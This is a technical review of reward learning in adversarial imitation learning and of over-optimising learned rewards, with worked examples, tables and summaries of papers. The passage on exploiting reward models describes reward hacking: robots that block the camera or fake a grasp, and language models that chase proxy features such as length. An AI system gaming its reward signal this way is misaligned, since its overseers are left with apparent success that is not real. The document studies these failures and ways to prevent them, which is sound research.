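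$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log D] + \max\big(-\beta,\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-D)]\big).$$

The subscripts E and π mark averages over the expert's and the policy's data. (Xu and Denil's expanded formula swaps the two in the last terms, so this version follows their general definition.) The difference inside the maximum estimates a loss that can't be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate far below zero by memorising the expert's data, where −log(1 − D) has no upper limit. When the difference falls below −β, where β is a small tolerance, the algorithm steps in the opposite direction, which raises D on the policy's data and lowers it on the expert's.

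Since −log(1 − D) is also GAIL's reward, this floor pushes the policy's average reward to at least η times the expert's when β is zero. If η is 0.5 and the expert's states earn 4.6 each, the policy's states should earn at least 2.3 on average. A discriminator that uses an artefact to give the policy almost nothing would violate the floor. But the floor doesn't determine which of the policy's states earn the reward, so some of it could go to failures. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which states earn it depends on the network's tendencies.

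D depends heavily on η. Ignoring the floor, the ideal D under this loss is η times the ratio of expert to policy visits, capped at 1. Suppose half of the policy's episodes succeed. D for a success is then 1 if η is 0.5, but 0.2 if η is 0.1. If η stays at 0.5 while the policy improves until it always succeeds, D falls back to 0.5, as in GAIL. Xu and Denil note that η should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed. Old failures in the replay data probably make the fixed value less harmful.

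The experiments tested the new loss on a simulated walker and on a robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack two cubes. The reward came from images, while the policy received the state directly. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, with 50 each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Each method had five runs. All methods came close to the expert on the walker. GAIL without image alterations or other regularisers failed to learn lifting, whereas the new loss reached near-expert performance and learned faster than a heavily regularised GAIL. On stacking, the regularised GAIL began to overfit at 10 million environment steps. The new loss did far better but still fell short of the best possible performance.

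Tests on separate data from the lifting task match the intended mechanism. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer new expert demonstrations as successes, while the discriminator trained with the new loss and η at 0.5 continued to classify all of them as successes. Both classified nearly all failures correctly. The discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when it was high. When Xu and Denil gave the irrelevant objects different shapes in the demonstrations, their loss still outperformed GAIL.

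### Removing successful episodes from the negative examples

A more direct way to test the effect of false negatives is to remove them from the training data. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) does this in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". The discriminator scores whole episodes, and the policy receives a reward only at the end, so survival bias can't explain the results.

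Their diagnostic method, oracle filtering, uses the true reward to remove successful episodes from the policy's data before the discriminator trains on it. This is not a practical remedy, because imitation learning assumes that the true reward is unavailable. They therefore propose fake conditioning, which pairs each policy episode with a different, randomly chosen instruction. An episode in which the agent reaches the yellow key is a success for its own instruction but almost certainly a failure for "pick up a box". The discriminator can then recognise negative examples by the mismatch between episode and instruction, without relying on an artefact, although an artefact could still help.

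The practical version adds a second discriminator, the done detector, which learns to tell complete demonstrations from unfinished ones. The policy's reward is the average of the two discriminators. The table shows success rates with roughly 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations per task, a sixty-fourth of the number behavioural cloning needed to exceed 99% success.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up by location | Put one object next to another |
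|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Fake conditioning with done detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Oracle filtering corrects labels, but it also gives the discriminator information about the true reward that GAIL lacks, so its gain over GAIL may overstate the harm from false negatives. Fake conditioning does not have this information, yet it performs about as well as oracle filtering on two tasks and much better on the third, which makes the false-negative explanation more convincing. GAIL also improved greatly with more data, reaching 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9% with the full set of demonstrations.

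The problem also affects agents trained on a single instruction. When that instruction was to go to a red ball, oracle filtering raised GAIL's success rate from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations.

### Why human demonstrations are harder

Recordings of humans contain more artefacts than recordings of a trained policy. Orsini and colleagues describe an operator who pauses to think about the next move, so the same state sometimes leads to a pause and sometimes to an action. Another artefact is the mismatched episode lengths in their door and hammer tasks. To match the recordings, a policy may have to make the same movement at a different speed.

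This may be why the discriminator worked better on human data when it saw only states, whereas including actions improved performance on most tasks with synthetic demonstrations. Such artefacts also fit the finding that human data needs discriminators with fewer hidden units and stronger regularisation. A single hidden layer was best on every task.

Some recordings of the hammer task had low returns, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that the operator failed in them. These recordings are labelled 1, so the discriminator learns to score the behaviour in them highly. Treating the policy's data as unlabelled can't remove the resulting false positives, because Xu and Denil's loss assumes that every demonstration is a success.

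Experiments with that loss have given conflicting results. Blondé and colleagues found that it failed on every control task they tried. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, it beat spectral normalisation, their best regulariser overall, on both tasks with human demonstrations. As with the gradient penalty, differences in tuning probably explain much of the disagreement, because this loss is very sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate.

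The kind of data may also matter. Blondé and colleagues used trained policies to generate their demonstrations, which consisted of joint states rather than images, so they probably contained few artefacts for the loss to counteract. Xu and Denil's demonstrations were also synthetic, but their discriminator used images, which can contain many artefacts.

Orsini and colleagues found that an unbounded version of the loss did much better on the robot-hand tasks, which include both tasks with human data, while the bounded version did better on locomotion. This counts against the idea that the floor in the loss protects against artefacts. Two human-data tasks with the same robot hand are also too few to show that the loss suits human demonstrations in general.

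### When does a policy exploit the error?

TRAIL's experiments, the bottleneck results and the GAIL comparisons with unlabelled data all show the policy losing its learning signal. None of them shows a policy earning a high discriminator reward by reproducing an artefact. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how this might happen. If the discriminator relies on spurious features, the policy may converge to a part of the state space with no meaningful behaviour.

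Xu and Denil document policies exploiting a reward model, but the model was supervised and stayed fixed while the policies trained. They trained it on states with known rewards, taken from policies at different stages of learning. The walker learned to strike a walking pose and stand still. The lifting arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, which the model still scored highly. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

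Xu and Denil's remedy is to mask the predicted reward with a discriminator, D. The states with known rewards serve as positive examples, and the policy's states are unlabelled. The policy receives the model's predicted reward where D is above 0.5 and zero elsewhere. This discourages unfamiliar states only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and Denil assume. If a predicted reward were negative, replacing it with zero would raise the policy's reward.

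With the mask, policies performed about as well on lifting as those trained on the true reward. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, a common defence, helped at first on the walker, but performance later fell because none of the models was reliable on the new states. A mask that treated all of the policy's states as negative examples led to rewards that were too low on lifting, whereas the unmasked model's rewards were too high.

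A variant of fake conditioning in the BabyAI experiments may be another case. Its positive and negative examples are both expert episodes, and only the instructions differ. Artefacts that separate expert from policy therefore don't help the discriminator, but it also never trains on the policy's behaviour. On the task of putting one object next to another, this variant succeeded 97.9% of the time with an eighth of the demonstrations but only 53.1% with all of them, compared with GAIL's 94.9%. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to exploit the discriminator.

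An additional reward designed for this situation comes from a discriminator that compares expert and policy episodes without seeing the instruction. It raised the success rate only to 78.5% with all the demonstrations, and lowered it to 83.3% with an eighth of them. The done detector, which never trains on the policy's behaviour either, raised the two rates to 99.6% and 99.0%. The drop to 53.1% may therefore have a cause other than exploitation, such as a reward that contains too little information about whether the task is finished.

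## What happens when a policy keeps optimising a fixed learned reward?

Suppose an expert chooses between two actions, A and B, and picks A 70% of the time, while the policy picks A 50% of the time. The ideal logits are log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for A and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for B. If we freeze these logits and use them as the reward, A always gets a higher reward than B, so the policy picks A more and more often until it never picks B.

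| Policy's share of A | Average frozen reward | KL(policy, expert) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.09 | 0.087 |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.023 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.026 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.116 |
| 100% | 0.34 | 0.357 |

The reward keeps rising, but imitation improves only until the policy reaches 70%. Above about 88%, the policy is further from the expert than when it started. This overshoot happens without any discriminator error, and it happens with any reward formula that rises with the logit. If the discriminator kept training, the effect of both logits on the policy would shrink, reaching zero at 70%.

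The overshoot has a simple cause. If p is the new policy and p₀ is the one the discriminator trained on, the average frozen logit equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, p_0) - \mathrm{KL}(p, \text{expert}).$$

The frozen logit therefore rewards distance from the old policy as well as closeness to the expert. Subtracting KL(p, p₀) as a penalty leaves only the reward for closeness to the expert, and the best policy then matches the expert's 70% exactly. With half the penalty weight the policy settles at 84%, and with double the weight at 60%.

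### Why a fixed reward has its maximum at an extreme

A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state-action pair. The policy's return is the sum, over all pairs, of this frequency times the pair's reward, so with a fixed reward, the return is a linear function of the occupancy measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to study proxy rewards geometrically. When there are finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

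A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. An expert who mixes actions is usually between corners, so a fixed reward can make that expert optimal only by making other policies equally good. In the two-action example, A and B must have equal rewards, which makes every mixture of them optimal. A deterministic expert is easier to reproduce because it is at a corner.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for randomness, removes this restriction because entropy isn't linear in the visits. With a bonus of weight 1, the best policy for a single choice picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. Fixed rewards of log 0.7 and log 0.3 therefore produce the expert's 70/30 mixture exactly.

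### How the true return can rise and then fall

When the policy overshoots in the two-action example, it fails to match the expert but doesn't necessarily do worse at the task. If A is the better action and the expert's choices of B are mistakes, the frozen reward makes the policy better than the expert. The true return is linear in how often the policy takes each action, so with only two actions it either rises or falls throughout as the policy shifts towards A. It can rise and then fall only if there are at least three actions.

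Take a single choice among three actions, with these rewards:

| Action | Frozen reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The policy starts with a probability of one third on each action and always moves in the direction that raises the frozen reward fastest. At first, it mainly reduces the probability of C, which has the lowest value under both rewards. By the time C is gone, the policy picks A 53% of the time and B 47%, and the frozen reward has risen from 0.63 to 0.95 and the true reward from 0.50 to 0.74. After that, the policy can raise the frozen reward only by replacing B with A, which adds another 0.05 but lowers the true reward back to 0.50.

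Karwowski and colleagues explain over-optimisation in the same way. While the policy is inside the polytope, it can follow the proxy reward freely, and the true return rises as long as the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees. At each face it reaches, the policy has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return.

They tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew random pairs of rewards, blended each pair to create proxies at different distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true return dropped after its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This share depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't predict how often a discriminator's reward would fail.

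The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early, which takes as input an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below the sine of that angle times the proxy's steepest possible gain. In the three-action example, the angle is 35 degrees and the threshold is 0.45. The gain per unit of distance is 0.78 before the bend and 0.07 after it, so training stops at the bend.

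Stopping there keeps the true reward at 0.74, but always choosing B would raise it to 1. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop but on average lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the supplied limit, and any particular limit would be hard to justify for a discriminator trained on a handful of demonstrations.

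### When is a fixed reward safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising one reward can never lower another. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

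Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Two rewards are unhackable on this set only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) This again follows from linearity, because unless the two returns increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

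Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because such a change is still possible within that set. A finite set of policies does allow safe proxies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order, but a reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

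Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A reward counts as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, even a pair that training would never reach. Rewards are therefore normally hackable, and hackability alone doesn't predict that training will go wrong.

The theorem is also relevant to GAIL's endpoint, although this connection is an inference and not a result in the paper. Once the policy matches the expert, the ideal reward is constant, and it is safe to optimise because it contains no information about the task. If the aim is to match an expert who mixes two actions, no other fixed reward is safe, because any reward that favours one action gives a higher score to always choosing that action than to the expert's mixture.

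A positive constant reward can still cause survival bias when episode lengths vary. A real network may also output higher values for pairs that neither the expert nor the policy visits, and a policy that keeps training on the frozen network could move towards those pairs.

### Measuring the decline in language models

Gao and colleagues provided the standard measurement of over-optimisation in 2022. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then trained a language model to maximise the reward from a frozen proxy, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

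They used two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

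The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later decline, and both have different values for the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

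Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, whereas four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

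In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped moving sooner, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A penalty can still be useful, because in cases like the two-action example the policy needs to stop at the right distance.

Noise in the proxy doesn't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, gold reward rises by half a point on average for every extra point of proxy reward. It therefore keeps rising as the proxy does. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after extra length has stopped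 improving the answers.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The formula fit the win rate with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the win rate from declining and may have made the decline worse, which suggests that length was not the only cause.

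The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a theoretical result that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. This is a stronger result than that of Karwowski and colleagues, who found no drop in most runs in small environments. The two results are compatible because they cover different forms of optimisation.

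Aouad and colleagues filled a gap in the original study, which had found no clean rule for the effect of data. They prove that in a simplified model with M comparisons and a KL budget of K,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of the gold reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is small, the limit grows with √K, which is Gao and colleagues' d. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the initial policy can't raise the limit.

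The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data for this proxy barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. For the larger proxies, the √(log M) form fitted significantly better. It still explained around 95% of the variation when about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

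If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

The theorem predicts a plateau, not a decline. Its proof uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and under such a proxy the expected gold reward always equals the expected proxy reward. A decline therefore requires a proxy that systematically overestimates the reward of the selected answers. Aouad and colleagues tested only selection and reweighting of existing answers, and did not train a policy on the proxy.

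Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on rewards from frozen judges, which are language models that compare two stories and pick the better one. The reference was a gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes for stories. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict.

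After training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of a fixed set of human-written stories, up from 60.0% before. The policy trained on its verdicts peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the later one about 85% of the time. A policy trained with the untrained judge was rated 542 at the same step, so the more accurate judge eventually produced the worse policy.

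These policies generated new stories throughout training, and the judge compared those new stories. Fresh data from the policy is therefore not enough to prevent a decline if the reward stays fixed.

Answer-only judges were less accurate on the fixed stories than reasoning judges, but policies trained with answer-only judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, but Raychev and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to how high a policy trained with it will peak.

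The gold judge used to compare the two judge types also gives only answers and comes from the same model family, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two types also differed in training, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference in results.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

Earlier experiments in robotics and games showed this kind of failure. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand on human judgements, and it learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Skalse and colleagues explain that it did this by placing itself between the camera and the ball.

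Gao and colleagues classify this case as an error in the labels, because the people judging the videos thought they saw a grasp. It is therefore not a clean example of over-optimising a fixed proxy. A reward model that predicted the judges' labels perfectly would have made the same mistake, and more labels from the same camera angle would not have corrected it.

The 2018 Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues are closer to the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured. Skalse and colleagues report that the learned reward and the true score first rose together, and that the true score then collapsed suddenly while the learned reward kept rising. A sudden collapse is harder to guard against than the smooth decline in Gao and colleagues' formulas, because the early part of the curve gives little warning.

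Neither of these rewards came from a discriminator that compares an expert with a policy, and neither did the supervised model that Xu and Denil's walker exploited.

### Can a new policy learn from a frozen imitation reward?

Researchers who want to reuse a reward learned from demonstrations test it by freezing it and training a new policy from scratch. GAIL's final discriminator should fail this test because its ideal reward is flat. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to avoid this problem by giving the discriminator a special form:

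$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}.$$

The discriminator takes the policy's probability π(a|s) for each action as an input and learns only f. Its logit, f − log π, is the reward during training and goes to zero when the policy matches the expert. But f itself doesn't go to zero. In the two-action example, it converges to log 0.7 for A and log 0.3 for B, whatever the current policy does. A new policy trained on this frozen f with an entropy bonus of weight 1 picks A 70% of the time. Without the bonus, it would again pick A every time.

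This f still has the drawback that it depends on how the environment works. Fu and colleagues show that it equals the advantage of the expert's action, which measures how good the action is compared with the average in that state. If going left leads to the exit of a maze, f rewards going left, and it continues to do so after someone blocks that path.

They therefore split f into a reward g(s) that depends only on the state and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. The shaping term captures the information about routes, so g can represent the goal alone. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates these conditions. A task that penalises energy use doesn't meet the second condition,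 because the penalty depends on the action.

Fu and colleagues report that AIRL recovered the exact reward in small artificial problems. On continuous control tasks with changed dynamics, new policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal or nearly optimal, while GAIL and earlier methods failed to generalise. Later results were less consistent. Peng and colleagues found that in a mirrored maze with internal walls, retraining on AIRL's reward worked only when they added an information bottleneck.

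Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, keep the reward and the discriminator as separate networks. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and the discriminator estimates the ratio between the expert's and the policy's visits to each state. The reward network's weights θ then move against the gradient

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}\Big(\sum_t h\big(\rho_E(s_t)/\rho_\theta(s_t)\big),\ \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big),$$

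where the covariance is over the policy's rollouts, T is their length, α is the weight of the entropy bonus, and h is a decreasing function that depends on the chosen divergence. This step raises the reward for rollouts through states that the expert visits more often than the policy.

When the policy matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so the first sum is the same for every rollout and the covariance is zero. The updates then stop because the discriminator is flat, but the reward network keeps its learned shape.

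Ni and colleagues learned rewards from a single expert trajectory, froze them, and trained new policies on them to convergence. The rewards from f-IRL and from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, produced policies that scored close to the expert on the simulator's true reward. Optimising a frozen reward learned from demonstrations for a long time therefore doesn't always produce a poor policy. But the final returns don't show whether performance had peaked earlier, and the new policies were trained in the same environments in which the rewards were learned.

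AIRL performed poorly in these experiments even as an imitation method, despite extensive tuning. To make the comparison fair, Ni and colleagues had replaced its original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which may have affected the result. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how well AIRL's transferable rewards work with SAC and with standard reinforcement learning, and proposes a hybrid of methods to improve transfer.

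BC-IRL, which Szot and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the reward for what a retraining test measures, which is how useful the reward is for training a policy. According to *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximum-entropy methods raise the reward around the demonstrations, while BC-IRL adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely. A reward with a sharp peak at each recorded point would do badly by this criterion if it did not guide the policy towards the peaks.

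## Does updating the discriminator prevent over-optimisation?

Suppose the expert never takes some action C, but the discriminator wrongly gives it a logit of 2. GAIL's formula turns this into a reward of 2.13, about three times the 0.69 for a logit of 0, so the policy takes C more often. If the reward were fixed, C would keep earning 2.13. In adversarial imitation, each new use of C enters the discriminator's training data with the label 0, and no expert examples of C have the label 1. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that C came from the expert therefore falls towards 0, and so does the reward.

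Updating the discriminator also lowers the reward for an action that the expert does use if the policy starts to take it more often. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) describes GAIL's objective as a combination of matching the expert's distribution, penalising the policy's own distribution, and maximising entropy. A fixed reward lacks the penalty on the policy's own distribution.

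Updating the discriminator corrects an error only after the policy has exploited it, which matters if the policy controls a physical robot. The correction also depends on how far the policy moves between discriminator updates.

### How far should the policy move in each round?

Suppose the expert picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the policy starts at 50% each. If the policy fully maximises its reward before each discriminator update, it first moves to 100% A, which is the overshoot on a frozen reward. The updated logit for A is log(0.7/1) = −0.36, while the logit for B has no upper limit because the policy never picks B. The policy therefore switches to 100% B, and in the next round it switches back. Both of these policies are further from the expert than the starting policy, even though the discriminator is perfect in every round.

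A KL penalty can stop this. Let the policy maximise the average logit minus β times KL(new policy, current policy). With q for the expert's probabilities, the best new policy is

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p_{\text{old}}(a)\left(\frac{q(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1, the old policy cancels out, and the new policy matches the expert's 70/30 split after one round. For other values of β, each round multiplies the policy's error by 1 − 1/β, where the error is the policy's log odds of A minus the expert's. The table shows how often the policy picks A.

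| KL weight β | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 76% | 68% | 71% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 84% | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 89% | 26% | 98% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a frozen reward, the penalty's weight determined where the policy ended up. When the discriminator is retrained each round, any weight above 0.5 leads the policy to the expert's 70%, and the weight affects only how it gets there. Below 0.5, the policy's swings grow. Taking a few small gradient steps per round works much like a large weight, since the policy can't change much before the discriminator is retrained.

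In *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, Arenz and Neumann (2020) turn this penalty into a general method. They point out that a discriminator's reward is specific to the current policy and quickly becomes invalid if the policy changes greedily, which is why the usual convergence proofs require small policy updates. AIRL already contains the penalty because the −log π term in its reward changes with the policy during the update, which has the same effect as penalising KL divergence from the old policy.

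Their central lemma states that, with an ideal discriminator, any policy that scores better on the penalised objective is also closer to the expert in reverse KL, however large the step. This is true for a single choice but false as stated for longer tasks. For example, an agent might pick the left or right corridor at the start and then stay in it forever. The expert goes left 70% of the time and the policy 50%. The discriminator's logit counts at every step, but the KL penalty is averaged over steps and is zero after the first, because the agent has no more choices to make. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step makes up 1% of the discounted visits, so the penalty's effective weight is 0.01. Maximising the objective then makes the policy go left almost always, which raises the reverse KL from 0.087 to 0.357.

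The mistake is a factor of 1 − γ, because the KL divergence between whole episodes is the discounted sum of the per-step penalties, not their average. Correcting this makes the penalty 100 times larger in this example, and the policy reaches 70% again. A per-step KL penalty that looks strict can therefore be far too weak in a task where early choices determine what happens later. For the same reason, AIRL's built-in penalty, which has a weight of 1 per step, does not guarantee improvement after a large update.

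Arenz and Neumann's experiments on simulated robots somewhat support the broader idea. Their offline method, which learns from stored data without acting in the environment, outperformed behavioural cloning and seemed to work best with many policy and discriminator updates per round.

### Adding the policy's data to a success classifier

A robot's reward can also come from a classifier that recognises success. The user collects examples of the finished task, such as images of an object at its goal, and trains the classifier to separate them from other states. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) warns that a policy can learn to exploit such a classifier, and that it is unclear which states to use as negative examples. Its method, VICE, retrains the classifier in every round with the current policy's states and actions as negatives. VICE uses AIRL's form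 of discriminator and the logit as the reward, but needs only examples of the outcome, not demonstrations of how to reach it.

VICE can ask for success at every time step (the ALL version) or at least once in an episode (ANY). This changes how rewards combine over time. In ANY, with p for the probability of success at a step, the value is

$$Q_t = \log\big(p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{Q_{t+1}}\big),$$

so steps without success cost little if the agent succeeds later.

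Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on the same success examples and on states from a random policy. A third agent received the true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. The three simulated tasks were moving a point through a maze, making a four-legged robot crawl to a goal 3 metres away, and pushing an object with a robot arm. The maze and the pushing task used images. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs.

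| Task | Version | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Crawling | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Crawling | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the crawling robot hardly got closer to its goal, or ended up further away. VICE solved both this task and the pushing task. In the maze, the difference was small compared with the spread between runs. VICE even beat the true signal on the two harder tasks, probably because the true signal is 0 almost everywhere and gives an untrained policy no direction, while a discriminator's output changes gradually.

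These results show that the fixed classifier was a poor reward, but not that the policies exploited it. A robot would end far from the goal if it found states that the classifier wrongly scored highly, but also if it received no useful signal. The classifier's scores for the final policies would distinguish these cases. VICE's discriminator differs from the baseline classifier in its negative examples, and it also takes the policy's action probabilities into account.

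### Cycling, forgetting and stale data

VICE trains only on the latest policy's data. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warns that a classifier trained this way can cycle forever with the policy and lose every time, as in the bottom row of the KL table. He treats imitation as a two-player game, where responding to the opponent's last move is generally a bad strategy. He suggests training against all past policies with equal weight and rewarding unpredictability.

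With equal weighting, the policies in the two-action example match the expert only on average. If the policy starts with a 50% chance of picking A and fully maximises the reward in each round, it picks A, then B, then A, then A. The five policies, including the initial one, together pick A exactly 70% of the time, but the last four are each deterministic. To imitate the expert, a user would have to keep all the policies and draw one at random for each episode. Most experiments keep only the last policy, so they also need small policy updates.

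Training on old data can also keep the discriminator from forgetting past exploits. Once the policy stops using an exploit, the latest negatives no longer include it, and nothing in the training loss keeps its score low. As the network's weights change, the score may rise until the policy finds the exploit again. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained every discriminator in its comparison on samples from the previous 20 rounds, to keep the rewards from overfitting the current policy's samples. On most tasks each round had 20,000 steps, so the negatives could come from up to 400,000 steps.

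The drawback of old negatives is that they come from earlier policies, which can bias the reward. Suppose the policy now matches the expert at 70% A, but the stored data still averages 60% A. The ideal logits are then log(0.7/0.6) = 0.15 for A and log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 for B, so the reward pushes the policy past the expert's 70%. This bias fades as newer data raises the average, which takes longer with a larger buffer. Weighting recent data more heavily would reduce the bias while keeping some examples of old exploits.

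A slow discriminator causes a similar overshoot, and the slower it is, the smaller the policy updates have to be. Suppose the discriminator's logits are based on the previous round's policy, while the KL penalty is measured from the current one. With a KL weight of 1, which previously solved the problem in one step, the policy's share of A goes through 50%, 70%, 84%, 84%, 70% and 50%, and then repeats. With a weight of 2, it overshoots to 74% and then settles at 70%.

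Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round removes the lag, but can make it a near-perfect classifier whose reward has plateaus. Arenz and Neumann note that practitioners update the discriminator only slightly to avoid this. Christiano mentions in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that experiments with adversarial networks show the two sides need to be roughly matched. A low discriminator learning rate, which worked well for some agents without a regulariser, keeps the reward steady but gives the policy more time to exploit each error.

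### Differences the discriminator can't detect

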